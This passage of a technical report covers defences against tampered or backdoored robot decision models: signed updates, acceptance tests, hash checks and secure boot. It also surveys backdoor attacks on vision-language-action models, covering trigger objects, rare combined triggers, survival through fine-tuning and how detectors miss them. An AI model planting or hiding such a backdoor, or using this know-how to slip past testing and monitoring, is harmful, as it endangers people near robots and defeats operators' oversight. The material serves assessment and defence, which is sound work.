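The parts of a single robot can also have very different checks. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, the main computer in an autonomous machine typically verifies its software at start-up, but the machine's sensors may have no signature check. Even when a sensor's firmware is signed, the signature typically doesn't cover the calibration tables and settings that also affect what the sensor reports. An assessor should therefore ask whether each component's updates are signed.

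Existing technology can do all of this. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a study of the security chips in cars, describes a standard arrangement in which the carmaker controls a root key, which authorises the intermediate keys that sign the firmware. The signature covers both the software and its metadata, which identifies the package and where it belongs.

### Acceptance tests for a package's origin

An assessor can test how a robot checks update packages without knowing how the maker builds them, if the maker supplies some deliberately faulty ones. The tests require a spare robot that can't fall or hit anyone, preferably with its motors unpowered, because a failed test leaves the robot running software not meant for it.

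The assessor should test a genuine package first. If the robot rejects it, perhaps because the battery is low or the server is unreachable, then rejecting the faulty packages would not show that the robot had detected their faults. Each faulty package should differ from the genuine one in only one respect, so that the assessor knows which fault caused the rejection.

| Package | Correct result | What a wrong result means |
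|---|---|---|
| Genuine | The robot installs it and reports the new version | If refused, the set-up is faulty and the other results are meaningless |
| One bit altered, nothing else changed | Refused | If accepted, the robot doesn't detect even accidental damage |
| One bit altered, with every checksum and unsigned hash recalculated | Refused because the signature doesn't match | If accepted, anyone who knows the format can change a package |
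| Signed by an unknown key | Refused because the robot doesn't trust the signer | If accepted, the robot checks that a signature is valid but not whose it is |
| Unsigned | Refused because the signature is missing | If accepted, an attacker can remove the signature and avoid the check |
| Genuine, but for another robot model | Refused as incompatible | If accepted, the robot checks who made a package but not which robot it is for |

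The two tests with an altered bit are easy to confuse. A robot with Unitree's design would probably refuse the first package because the MD5 value would not match, and a careless assessor might conclude that the robot detects tampering. The second package reveals the problem. A maker that encrypts its packages should make this change before encryption, using only keys and constants that are also present in the robot. VicOne recommends nearly the same test, in which a maker checks whether a modified image passes using whatever key material is available.

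A robot with working signature software can still fail the unknown-key test if it checks the signature using a public key supplied in the package itself. The signature check passes, but it shows only that the same person made the signature and the key. The robot has to use a public key that it already trusts, or one signed with a trusted key.

The test with a package for another model matters more for weights than for most firmware. Firmware built for different hardware will often fail to start, but weights from a network of the same shape will load normally and may produce commands suited to different arms or cameras. The assessor should also edit the package's label to name the right model, leave the signature unchanged, and try again. If the robot accepts it, the signature doesn't cover the metadata.

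A correct refusal also has to leave the robot as it was. The assessor should record the hashes of the installed software and model files before each test, then check them afterwards and again after a restart. The hashes should match, and the robot should still run its previous version. The log should record the reason for the refusal, and the fleet server should show a failed update. A robot fails the test if it shows an error message but has already overwritten part of the model, or if it keeps the rejected file and installs it at the next start-up.

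Every installer needs its own tests. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, separates updates to executable software from "data load operations" that deliver maps, settings and missions. A robot maker could easily treat a 6 GB file of weights as a data load and check it less strictly. A warehouse robot that accepts firmware over the network, models from a separate server and either kind from a USB stick has four routes to test. Testing six packages on each route takes 24 trials. The maker can automate most of them and repeat them whenever it changes an installer.

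The drone survey also suggests fuzzing, which means sending the installer many malformed packages to see whether any crash it or get through. This can find mistakes that six planned packages would miss, such as an installer that unpacks a file before checking its signature, which exposes the unpacking code to anyone who can send it a package. An older genuine package is also worth trying, but it tests rollback protection, because the maker did sign it.

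Some makers will refuse to supply faulty packages. An assessor can still try to install a genuine package with one bit changed and a package meant for another robot model, since neither test needs the maker's help. The maker could run the remaining tests at its own premises while the assessor watches. If the maker refuses that too, the buyer has only the maker's word that the robots check signatures, and should record the origin of their updates as unproven.

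## Why a replaced model can pass ordinary tests

A robot with the wrong decision model can appear to work normally for two reasons. Replacing the model's weights doesn't change the robot's other programs, which produce most of what an operator sees. The replacement can also behave like the original until a particular trigger appears.

### What a swap leaves unchanged

*SoK*, the survey of humanoid security by Surve and colleagues, puts real-time control, communication between programs and decision-making in separate layers. Replacing the model file changes only the decision-making layer. In the warehouse, the robot still walks normally, the network service still connects to the fleet server, and the logging program still records whatever commands the new model issues.

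A typical health check confirms that the model's program is running, responds on time, and issues commands within the joints' limits. A replacement network of the same shape as the original will usually pass. It has the same number of weights, so it needs the same memory and does the same amount of arithmetic for each decision, and a monitor of memory and processor load shows nothing unusual. The version number on the operator's screen may come from a separate settings file, which the attacker can leave unchanged. The status reports that researchers captured from the Unitree G1 would also look the same.

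These checks catch a damaged file or a network built for different hardware. They would also catch a crude replacement, because a robot with random weights would fail its first pick and somebody would notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs a model that does the robot's normal work well, and the obvious starting point is a copy of the maker's model.

### Models that misbehave only on a trigger

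Since 2025, several groups have shown that a VLA can do its normal work well and still carry a backdoor. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists words, patterns of pixels, physical objects and the robot's own state as possible triggers. Some backdoors make the robot fail, while others make it do something the attacker chose.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *BadVLA*. They tested it mainly on OpenVLA, an open-source model, in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Their triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. With a trigger in view, the model completed 0 to 5% of its tasks. The arm started normally and then drifted from its path until the grasp failed, which an operator could easily mistake for an ordinary error.

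GoBA, short for goal-oriented backdoor attack, makes the robot carry out a task the attacker chose. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a box with a toxic warning label as the trigger. The attack was meant to make the arm pick up the box and put it on the right side of the work surface, whatever the instruction. The model π0 did this in 97.0% of triggered runs, and OpenVLA in 58.4%. In most of OpenVLA's other triggered runs, the arm touched the box but did not finish the task.

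The same paper describes an earlier attack, TrojanRobot (2024), which inserts an extra module in front of the part of the model that interprets images. The attacker must therefore be able to modify the model itself. The TrojanRobot paper reports tests on a real UR3e arm with 18 instructions, using robot policies built on four vision-language models.

The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns INFUSE, an attack on base models, which are the general-purpose VLAs that robot makers download and train further on their own data (fine-tuning). In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in a base model, fine-tuned the model on clean data as a customer would, and then measured the backdoor's effect.

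| | BadVLA | GoBA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA | π0, OpenVLA | OpenVLA, π0.5, SpatialVLA |
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation | Simulation and a real Franka arm |
| With the trigger | OpenVLA completes 0–5% of tasks | Attacker's goal reached in 97.0% (π0) or 58.4% (OpenVLA) of runs | OpenVLA completes 0–5% of tasks in simulation, 2–8% on the real arm |
| Task success without the trigger (clean model in brackets) | OpenVLA: 93–100% (95–98%) | π0: 87–99% (85–99%) | OpenVLA: 92–98% (95–98%) in simulation, 28% (29%) on the real arm |
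| After fine-tuning on clean data | Disputed | No test in the main experiments | The figures above are from after fine-tuning |
| Access the attacker needs | Control of training and of the weights | Ability to add examples to the training data | Control of the base model before release |

Acceptance tests fail to find these models because a buyer who measured how often each robot finished its work would see a difference of a few percentage points at most, as the row for task success without the trigger shows. GoBA's models often did slightly better than the clean ones.

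The attack success rates in BadVLA and INFUSE need careful reading because they measure how much of the robot's normal success the trigger removes, with a reduction if the backdoor also makes the model worse without the trigger. In one task, a real Franka arm had to knock over an object. With the trigger in view, the clean model succeeded in 45% of trials and the backdoored model in 8%. Without the trigger, they succeeded in 46% and 44%. The attack success rate is therefore (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%. The clean model already failed more than half the time, so a few extra failures on such a robot would be hard to notice.

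GoBA requires the least access, since the attacker never touches the model. But in the main experiments, one in ten training demonstrations was malicious. That many would be hard to slip into a large shared dataset. It's more plausible with the smaller set that a robot maker collects for one warehouse, where a single contractor might record a tenth of the examples.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

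Researchers disagree about whether BadVLA survives later training. *BadVLA* reports average attack success of 91 to 98% after backdoored models were retrained on new groups of tasks. When INFUSE's developers repeated the attack, clean fine-tuning cut its success to 31.7% on OpenVLA in simulation and 36.6% on the real arm. They argue that BadVLA works only if the attacker can influence the customer's own training. The question remains open because the experiments differed and both groups had an interest in the result they got.

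INFUSE is much better evidence than BadVLA, which VicOne cites, that fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, INFUSE's attack success still averaged 95.3% on OpenVLA in simulation, 85.9% on π0.5 and 79.8% on the real arm. The researchers found that fine-tuning changed the vision and language parts of the network 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the robot's joint readings and produce its movements, so a backdoor in the vision and language parts can survive.

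Whether a backdoor must survive further training depends on where the attacker inserts it. Someone who replaces the warehouse fleet's finished weights doesn't need it to survive, because nobody trains the model again on the robot. The next monthly release would overwrite the backdoor, though, unless the attacker also blocked updates. Someone who tampers with the base model does need the backdoor to survive training, but gains more if it does, because the maker would then include it in every monthly release and sign it each time.

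### How close the experiments come to a real attack

None of these experiments delivered a backdoored model through a robot's update channel. VicOne describes a hypothetical case in which a fleet of 50 mobile robots receives a backdoored model in a monthly update and then ignores obstacles near a yellow floor marker. The experiments in the table all used robot arms, so they don't show how well a backdoor would work on a robot that drives or walks around a warehouse.

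*BadVLA* and *GoBA* tested their attacks only in simulation, but others have since tried such attacks on real arms. *INFUSE* tested BadVLA on a Franka arm, and *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, ran GoBA on a WidowX arm controlled by π0.5. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports high success rates, both in simulation and on a real Franka arm, for a backdoor that makes the robot perform a long sequence of actions chosen in advance. Physical triggers are still harder to use than digital ones. *BEAT*, which studies agents built on vision-language models, notes that objects look different as the angle and lighting change, which makes them difficult to implant as reliable triggers.

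The trigger can be the robot arm's starting position, as in *State Backdoor* (2026), rather than something the camera sees. A tester who always began from the same standard pose could show the arm thousands of objects without setting off the backdoor.

### What random testing can show

Suppose the warehouse maker tests each monthly release in 1,000 scenes drawn at random from normal work, and the robot does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the chance of a dangerous failure is p per scene, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The maker can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3% in scenes like those it tested.

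If each of the 50 robots does 200 tasks a day, the fleet does 10,000, and a failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 30 dangerous failures a day. The 0.3% bound also applies only to scenes like those in the test, and the attacker can choose a trigger that the test didn't include.

If the trigger is present in 1 of every 10,000 scenes, the chance that it appears at least once in the 1,000 tests is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The testers would probably miss it, even though the fleet would encounter it about once a day.

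To have a 95% chance of meeting that trigger, the maker would need to test about 30,000 random scenes. At two minutes each, this would take one robot 1,000 hours, or almost 42 days, which is longer than the month between releases. All 50 robots could do it in 20 hours. A simulator could run the scenes without tying up the fleet, but it contains only the objects someone has added.

Even when the trigger appears during a test, the tester has to recognise that it caused the robot's behaviour. A model that completes 95% of its tasks will fail about 50 times in 1,000 tests even without an attack, so one more dropped box wouldn't stand out unless somebody examined each failure. The behaviour in GoBA would be easier to spot, because the robot competently does something nobody asked for.

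An attacker can also make the trigger much rarer by requiring two things at once. DropVLA, another attack on VLAs, makes the robot open its gripper when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and the image contains a red dot. If the word and the dot each appeared independently in 1 of 100 scenes, they would appear together in 1 of 10,000. A trigger that is absent from the warehouse until the attacker brings it in will not appear in a random test of any length.

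### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

The first applies to any such model. The backdoored version gives a different answer only when the input contains a valid digital signature, hidden in small changes that only the attacker knows how to make. A tester who can run both the clean and the backdoored model as often as they like still can't find an input on which the two differ, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which firmware signing also assumes, that the tester has realistic computing power, and that the tester can't look inside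 the model. Someone who can look inside may well find the part that checks the signature.

In the second result, the tester has every weight and all the training data but still cannot detect the tampering. The proof covers only certain simple networks. In one kind, called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers and training sets only the last. The attacker tampers only with the choice of random numbers. To distinguish the tampered model from an honest one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors, which the proof assumes no efficient algorithm can do. A similar proof covers a simple network with random weights and assumes that another problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

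A VLA with 3 billion trained weights isn't one of these networks, so the second result doesn't show that a backdoor in it would be invisible to somebody who can read the weights. If the assumptions hold, though, nobody can build a scanner guaranteed to work on every kind of network. The first result may also be hard to use against a robot's vision, since a camera would probably blur an exact pattern of tiny changes.

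Both proofs concern somebody who must judge a model by examining or running it. Somebody who knows the approved file's hash can still see at once that the file on the robot is different, even if they could never find out what the difference does.

### Searching for triggers and scanning weights

Published backdoors are much less perfect than those in the proofs, and detection finds some of them. A buyer could start by searching for the trigger. VicOne recommends testing a model in simulation with common objects, colour patterns and markers before an update reaches the fleet. If the trigger is among them, a few trials can reveal the problem, because BadVLA and GoBA made the robot fail its assigned task in nearly every triggered run. The tester needn't try every position, since BadVLA's pixel block worked about equally well wherever it appeared in the image.

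The test object may have to match the trigger closely, though. GoBA trained each model with a cookie packet of one size and tested it with three other sizes. With one exception, only the original size triggered the backdoor. A model trained on a packet with the normal printing also reacted to one covered in random noise, but models trained on a packet in one plain colour did not react to other plain colours. A tester with a slightly wrong packet could therefore conclude that the model was clean. Combinations of objects are even harder to test. A list of 1,000 objects is manageable, but it contains almost 500,000 pairs.

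For image classifiers, researchers can automate the search with a program that looks for a small change that pushes many different images into the same category. This is harder with a robot because a backdoor need not produce the same output each time, as *TMT* explains. The movements that take an arm to the attacker's box depend on where the arm and the box are.

Another approach is to compare the suspect model with one the buyer trusts. If the trusted model is the same release, the buyer only needs to compare hashes. If it is an earlier release, training has legitimately changed the weights, and the buyer has to decide which changes look suspicious. Based on INFUSE's measurements, an unusually large change in the vision or language part of a model that has supposedly only been fine-tuned would be suspicious. But this check doesn't help if the base model was already backdoored, because the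 later changes would look normal. The buyer can also run both models on recorded scenes and compare the movements they produce, but the recordings must contain the trigger.

INFUSE also reports that resetting the stored weights in up to 20% of the model's modules reduced the attack's success rate only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them also had little effect. *State Backdoor* reports that its attack was not stopped by image compression or by fine-pruning, which removes little-used parts of a network and then retrains it.

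### Watching the model's internal activity

The best recent detection results come from monitoring the numbers inside the network while the robot works. *TMT* trains two checks using only runs without a trigger. The first measures how far the network's internal representation of its inputs departs from those in normal runs. The second predicts how that representation should change from one layer to the next and measures the error. The system raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

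Its developers compared it with ten other detectors, which they adapted to VLAs where necessary. They trained each detector on three LIBERO tasks and tested it on other tasks. The table gives some of the results for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA. In each cell, the first number is the share of triggered runs that set off an alarm, and the second is the share of normal runs that did.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
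|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| Deep SVDD | 0% / 43.7% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 20.0% / 16.8% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |

Three detectors caught every BadVLA run, probably because BadVLA produces visibly disturbed behaviour. GoBA is harder to detect, since each movement looks reasonable and only the goal is wrong. STRIP's scores separated triggered GoBA runs from normal ones quite well, but the developers had to set its threshold without any triggered examples, and at that threshold STRIP missed 96% of the triggered runs.

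Detection improves when the detector is given normal runs from all the robot's tasks. TMT then caught 100% of BadVLA and DropVLA runs and 95.4% of GoBA runs, with false alarms in at most 1.6% of normal runs. A warehouse robot that does the same few jobs every day is closer to this case. On two unseen tasks with the real WidowX arm, TMT and a simpler detector called RND both caught every GoBA run with no false alarms. That test was small, though, and even 60 normal runs without a false alarm would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 5%.

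The figures for unseen tasks may overstate TMT's performance. The layer its second check monitors is selected only after the first check has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task and the system has confirmed it. On unseen tasks the first check alone caught only 15.2% of DropVLA runs, so a fleet that hadn't yet had a confirmed run might do much worse than the table suggests. TMT's developers also ran the comparison themselves and describe it as post hoc.

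False alarms are a practical problem for a large fleet. At the 8.6% rate from the GoBA test, the warehouse's 10,000 daily tasks would produce about 860 false alarms. If the trigger appeared once a day, the operator would have to find one real alarm among them, and on about one day in six there would be none to find. Even at the 0.6% rate from the BadVLA test, there would be about 60 false alarms a day. Such a system may be more useful for choosing which recordings a person should review than for stopping robots automatically.

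A run-time detector also can't show that a model is safe before installation, because it reacts only once the trigger has appeared. TMT took an average of 5.7 model decisions after the trigger appeared to detect DropVLA, and by then the robot could already have dropped what it was holding. TMT also needs access to the network's internal values, which the supplier of a closed model may not allow.

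Repair looks promising once the trigger is known. TMT's developers retrained backdoored models to respond to a scene with the trigger as they would without it. Task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96%, and normal performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But this retraining requires examples containing the trigger, so it doesn't help an owner who only suspects that a model has one.

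### When a hash settles the question

A hash comparison shows whether a robot holds the exact model its maker approved. It detects any change to the file, however well the replacement performs and however rare its trigger, with practically no false alarms. The owner needs an approved hash that the attacker can't change, such as one on a signed list, and a trustworthy program that reads the file the robot actually loads. For the warehouse fleet, comparing 50 hashes after each update would reveal any swapped model file, including one that 30,000 test scenes might miss.

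A hash can't show whether the approved model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data, or the maker started from a backdoored base model, the approved file contains the backdoor and every robot's hash will match. A hash also can't expose a backdoor that has been in a public model since its first release, because there is no earlier clean file to compare it with. In these cases, the buyer has to rely on behavioural evidence, such as trigger searches, tests in realistic scenes and run-time detectors, and on records of where the model and its training data came from. This evidence can reveal a backdoor, but a clean result only makes one less likely.

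## Extending secure boot to the model file

An attacker with root access to a warehouse robot could replace both the model and the program that checks its hash, so that the check always passes. Secure boot makes this attack much harder to sustain across a restart, because each program in the start-up sequence checks the next one before running it, beginning with code in the processor that nobody can change. The sequence commonly ends with the operating system, so a robot maker that wants it to cover the model's weights has to add that step itself.

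### How the chain works

*Secure Boot on Rockchip RK3588* (2026), by the German embedded Linux developer Pengutronix, describes how the chain starts on the chip used in Unitree's G1. The first three steps below follow that account, and the last two show how the chain usually continues on a Linux robot.

1. At power-on, the processor runs its boot ROM, a small program built into the silicon. Nobody can change it afterwards. It is the root of trust, and every later check assumes that it works correctly.
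2. The boot ROM reads the bootloader, the program that will start the operating system, from storage. The maker's public key comes with it. The boot ROM computes the key's hash and compares it with a hash that the robot maker burned into the chip's fuses, tiny memory cells that change only once.
3. If the hashes match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the bootloader's header. The header contains a hash of the rest of the bootloader, so the signature covers the whole program.
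4. The bootloader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system.
5. The kernel checks the system partition, the area of storage that holds the robot's programs, as it reads from it.

The fuses hold a hash of the key rather than the key itself because fuse space is scarce and expensive, as 3mdeb's *Enabling Secure Boot on ODROID M1 (RK3568B)* (2025) explains. In 3mdeb's version of step 4, on a related Rockchip chip, an early part of the bootloader checks a configuration that lists the hashes of all the images in the next package, much like a signed manifest.

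According to Pengutronix, the RK3588's hardware enforces checks only up to the bootloader, and device makers may choose their own method for later ones. A maker could therefore turn on the chip's secure boot, sign the bootloader correctly, and still ship a bootloader that starts any kernel it finds.

Texas Instruments' *Secure Boot*, a guide to one of the company's processors, lists other ways to break the chain by accident. The bootloader should not read its settings from an editable file or fall back to another way of starting. The maker should also turn off debugging options and either disable the root account or at least give it a password. The guide also recommends dm-verity, the Linux feature that usually performs step 5.

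### Where the chain commonly stops

dm-verity works because the system partition doesn't change between updates. It makes the partition read-only, and if somebody alters a byte by other means, the kernel refuses to read that part. But a robot also has to save logs, maps, calibration and Wi-Fi settings. These go on a second, writable partition that dm-verity can't cover, and weights that the robot downloads separately often go there too.

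An attacker who gains root on such a robot can replace the 6 GB weights file without changing anything else. At the next start, every signature check passes because none of the files they cover has changed, and the robot loads the replacement, even though its maker can truthfully advertise it as having secure boot.

The writable partition can also undermine the protection of the robot's programs. If the robot reads its list of startup programs from that partition, an attacker can add a program to the list and regain root after every restart. On the G1, an assessor should find out whether the supervising program's service list is stored there and whether anything checks a signature on it.

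A maker extending the chain to the model should put three things in the verified system partition: the program that checks the weights, the public key it uses, and the instruction to run it at start-up. The signed manifest can stay on the writable partition beside the weights, because any edit invalidates its signature. The key for the weights can be separate from the one in the chip's fuses. Keeping it in the system partition makes it easier to replace, since an ordinary signed firmware update can do it.

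### Two ways to check 6 GB

The simplest way to check the model file is to hash all of it when the robot loads it and compare the result with the hash in the manifest. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the stored hash takes up only 32 bytes. But the robot has to read all 6 GB before it can safely use any of the file, and the check does not detect later changes to the stored file.

The alternative is a hash tree, as in dm-verity. With blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes), the warehouse model has about 1.46 million block hashes of 32 bytes each. Each block holds 128 hashes, so these hashes fill 11,445 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill another 90, and the hashes of those 90 fit in a single block. The maker needs to sign only the hash of that last block, called the root hash. The whole tree takes about 47.3 MB, less than 1% of the model's size.

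When a program reads a block of the weights, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored in the tree. It also checks the block of the tree that contains that hash, and so on up to the root. The first read therefore takes four hash calculations. Later reads usually take fewer, because the kernel caches the parts of the tree it has already checked.

| | Hash of the whole file | Tree of block hashes |
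|---|---|---|
| When the robot checks | Once, at loading | Each time a block comes from storage |
| Extra storage | 32 bytes | About 47 MB |
| Data to read before using any weights | 6 GB | One block and its branch of the tree |
| Effect of a later change to the stored file | None until the next load | The read fails |

Linux offers hash trees in two forms, dm-verity and fs-verity. With dm-verity, the model would have its own read-only partition, and each monthly release would replace that partition's contents. fs-verity protects single files on an otherwise writable partition. It prevents changes to a file's contents, but somebody with root access can still delete the file and put another in its place. The model loader therefore has to get the file's fingerprint from the kernel and compare it with the signed manifest. This takes almost no time because the kernel doesn't need to read the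 6 GB again.

### The start-up delay

How much time the check adds at start-up depends on the storage and the processor. eMMC, the soldered flash memory common on small computers, transfers at most 400 MB per second in its fastest standard mode. A robot with this storage needs at least 15 seconds to read a 6 GB file, even without a check. If one processor core can hash 1 GB per second, hashing the file takes 6 seconds, but most of that can happen while the rest of the file is being read, so the check adds almost no delay.

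A loader that hashes the file and then opens it again to load the weights can be much slower. It may read all 6 GB twice and take 30 seconds, because a computer with 8 GB of memory, like the G1's main board, probably can't keep the first copy in memory while its other programs are running.

The 1 GB per second figure is an assumption, and a maker should measure the speed on its own robot. Many recent ARM processors have special instructions for SHA-256, without which hashing can be several times slower. At 200 MB per second, hashing the file would take 30 seconds and delay loading. A hash tree helps because several cores can hash different blocks at once. An ordinary SHA-256 calculation can't be split this way because each step depends on the one before.

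Even an extra 30 seconds hardly matters for a warehouse robot that restarts once a day, but it matters more for one that has to recover quickly after a crash or switch between several large models during a shift. A hash tree may suit such robots better, because it lets them start using the first weights before they have checked the last.

### The gap between checking a file and using it

If one program checks the model file's hash and a second program then reopens the file by name to load it, an attacker who can write to the partition could swap the file between the two steps. The check would pass, but the robot would run different weights. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

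The loader can avoid the problem by reading the weights into memory once, hashing that copy, and running the model from it. To save time and memory, many loaders instead map the file, so the operating system fetches pieces of it from storage as the program needs them. If the file is still writable, a change made after the check could reach the running model. A hash tree prevents this because the kernel checks each piece as it arrives. With fs-verity, the loader should open the file, compare its fingerprint with the one in the manifest, and then load from the open file rather than looking it up by name again.

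The loader can also check the wrong file. Some software converts a model into a faster form for a particular chip on the first run and saves the result. From then on the robot loads the converted file, so checking the original won't detect tampering with the file in use. The maker can convert the model before release and sign the converted version, or have the robot convert the checked original again at each start.

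### What Jetson and the RK3588 provide

NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are small computers used in many robots, and Rockchip's RK3588 both have the hardware for secure boot, but the robot maker has to set it up.

For Jetson, NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* tells the robot maker to generate the signing keys, burn the hash into the fuses and install signed software. Until this is done, the module has no robot maker's key to check software against. The fuse-based check ends at the bootloader. UEFI, standard start-up software also found in PCs, then uses its own keys to check what it loads, but the maker has to enable this separately.

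The RK3588 similarly checks for a key that the maker authorised when it activated secure boot on that board, according to the documentation of barebox, an open-source bootloader. Rockchip supplies a closed signing program, and Pengutronix has written an open replacement that works with barebox.

| | Jetson | RK3588 |
|---|---|---|
| Last program the chip's own check covers | Bootloader | Bootloader |
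| Next check | UEFI Secure Boot, enabled separately | Whatever the maker adds |
| Keys the fuses can authorise | Up to 16 on the Thor series, 15 of them revocable | One, with no way to revoke or replace it |
| Check on the weights | The maker has to add it | The maker has to add it |

A maker using Jetson Thor has to prepare all the keys it wants before burning the fuses, because the chip stores a single hash that covers the whole set. The maker also has to turn on revocation when it burns the fuses. NVIDIA suggests generating all 16 keys. With the RK3588, a maker that loses its only key can't release further firmware updates for the robots it has locked.

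Burning fuses is irreversible. Once the maker sets the fuse that puts a Jetson into production mode, the chip blocks nearly all further changes. OE4T, a project that supports Jetson in the Yocto system for building Linux, warns that a mistake could leave a module permanently unable to start. Developers therefore have good reason to leave test boards unlocked, and a maker in a hurry could ship robots unlocked too.

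Adding secure boot to robots already in service is harder than adding a signature check to an installer. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, which covers the company's DRIVE computers for vehicles, says that makers must enable secure boot during manufacturing, not in the field. NVIDIA's procedure for Jetson uses a USB connection to another computer, so someone would have to connect each of the warehouse operator's 50 robots in turn. The procedure would also carry a small risk of permanent failure for each robot.

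Pengutronix warns that on an unlocked RK3588 board, an attacker who compromises the step that writes the fuses could store the hash of their own key instead of the maker's. The board would then start the attacker's firmware and reject the maker's. Because the chip accepts only one key and that key can't be changed, the owner would have to replace the chip or the board.

It's worth testing that the lock works, because signed software starts normally even on an unlocked board. In *Secure Boot on Rock 5B*, a discussion on the board maker Radxa's forum, one user reported following Rockchip's guide and installing signed firmware, but the board would still start unsigned firmware. The user may have made a mistake, but a maker could easily make the same one without noticing.

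An assessor with a spare robot can try an unsigned bootloader, then an altered kernel, then a system partition with one byte changed, and finally a weights file with one byte changed. The robot should refuse each one at the corresponding stage. Between tests, the assessor should restore the genuine software and confirm that the robot starts. If the robot refuses the first three but loads the altered weights, its secure boot chain does not cover the model file.

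### What is known about robots on sale

Little public evidence shows which robots use these features. Mayoral-Vilches copied the complete file system from a production G1, which shows that he could read the robot's storage, but not whether its boot ROM checks a signature. Finding an RK3588 in a robot doesn't show whether secure boot is on either, because the chip works with it on or off.

Sources disagree about how secure the industry's machines generally are. Mayoral-Vilches writes that makers often ship insecure robots and that defences are still at an early stage, whereas *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes start-up checks on an autonomous machine's main computer as typical. Both could be right if they refer to different machines, because self-driving cars and research humanoids come from industries with very different practices. Boston Dynamics' Spot uses signed hash trees for its firmware,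 but a buyer would still have to ask whether those trees include the weights of any neural networks.

A buyer should ask whether the maker has burned the fuses on the robots it sells, since "supports secure boot" may describe only the chip. The buyer should also ask what checks the weights and what the robot does when the check fails. A robot that only logs the failure will still load the altered model.

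### How secure boot has failed

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes Caliptra as an open-source root of trust for data-centre processors. There's no evidence that any robot uses it, but it does a similar job to a robot's boot ROM, and specialists have examined it closely. Microsoft hired NCC Group to assess an early version in 2023. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a flaw in Caliptra's firmware update process.

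Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that make software break its own implicit rules without crashing, which automated testing tools rarely notice. The researchers had an AI model read the source code to look for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the Caliptra flaw could have allowed the root of trust to run unverified firmware. The flaw had a patch by the time Anthropic published its report on 2 December 2026.

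Public records describe two flaws in Caliptra's updates from the same year, and either could be the one Anthropic found. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how Caliptra's firmware tested a function's result incorrectly. This let an attacker bypass the check on another controller's firmware during an update done without a restart.

OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes how an attacker who already controlled that other controller could give Caliptra an unapproved memory address for the new firmware, then alter the firmware after Caliptra had checked it but before Caliptra loaded it. Caliptra's attestation, the signed report of what it is running, would still show the hash of the approved version. This vulnerability fits Help Net Security's description better because it concerns Caliptra's own firmware, but the match is unconfirmed.

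The flaw in CVE-2026-11835 is also in Caliptra's ROM. Code in ROM makes the best root of trust because nobody can alter it, but this also means that a maker generally can't repair the ROM in chips it has already produced. Corrected source code protects chips made with the new ROM. Robot makers should therefore ask chip suppliers which ROM version they are getting, and check the answer carefully, because the Caliptra record lists version 2.1.1 as both affected and fixed.

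In July 2024, the security firm Binarly disclosed PKfail, a problem with the keys behind Secure Boot. The platform key on a UEFI computer controls which other keys the computer accepts at start-up. Manufacturers had shipped hundreds of PC and server models with a firmware supplier's test key as the platform key, sometimes one with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. The private half of one such key had leaked online. Anyone with that private key and administrator access to an affected computer could approve their own start-up software, and the computer would still report that Secure Boot was enabled.

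Robot makers can make the same mistake, because they often start from a chip supplier's examples. NVIDIA's guide prints sample key values and warns that they are for demonstration only. An assessor can read the public key or its hash from a finished robot, compare it with the samples in the supplier's guides, and ask the maker to show that it holds the matching private key.

Correct code and a secret key are still not enough to stop an attacker who has the right tools and time alone with the robot. In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. They used a technique called fault injection, briefly lowering the processor's supply voltage at a chosen moment to make it malfunction. This gave them root access and let them read protected code and data.

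Fault injection requires physical access to the circuit board, so it affects one robot at a time. For the warehouse fleet, it is a much smaller danger than a flaw exploitable over Wi-Fi. It becomes more serious if the robots share a secret key, which an attacker could extract from one and use against the rest.

### What a successful check guarantees

If the checking code works correctly and only the maker can use the private key, a successful check shows that the bytes the robot read match what the maker approved. A whole-file hash confirms this once, when the robot loads the model, while a hash tree confirms it for each block as the robot reads it from storage. The approved model may still be unsafe or out of date.

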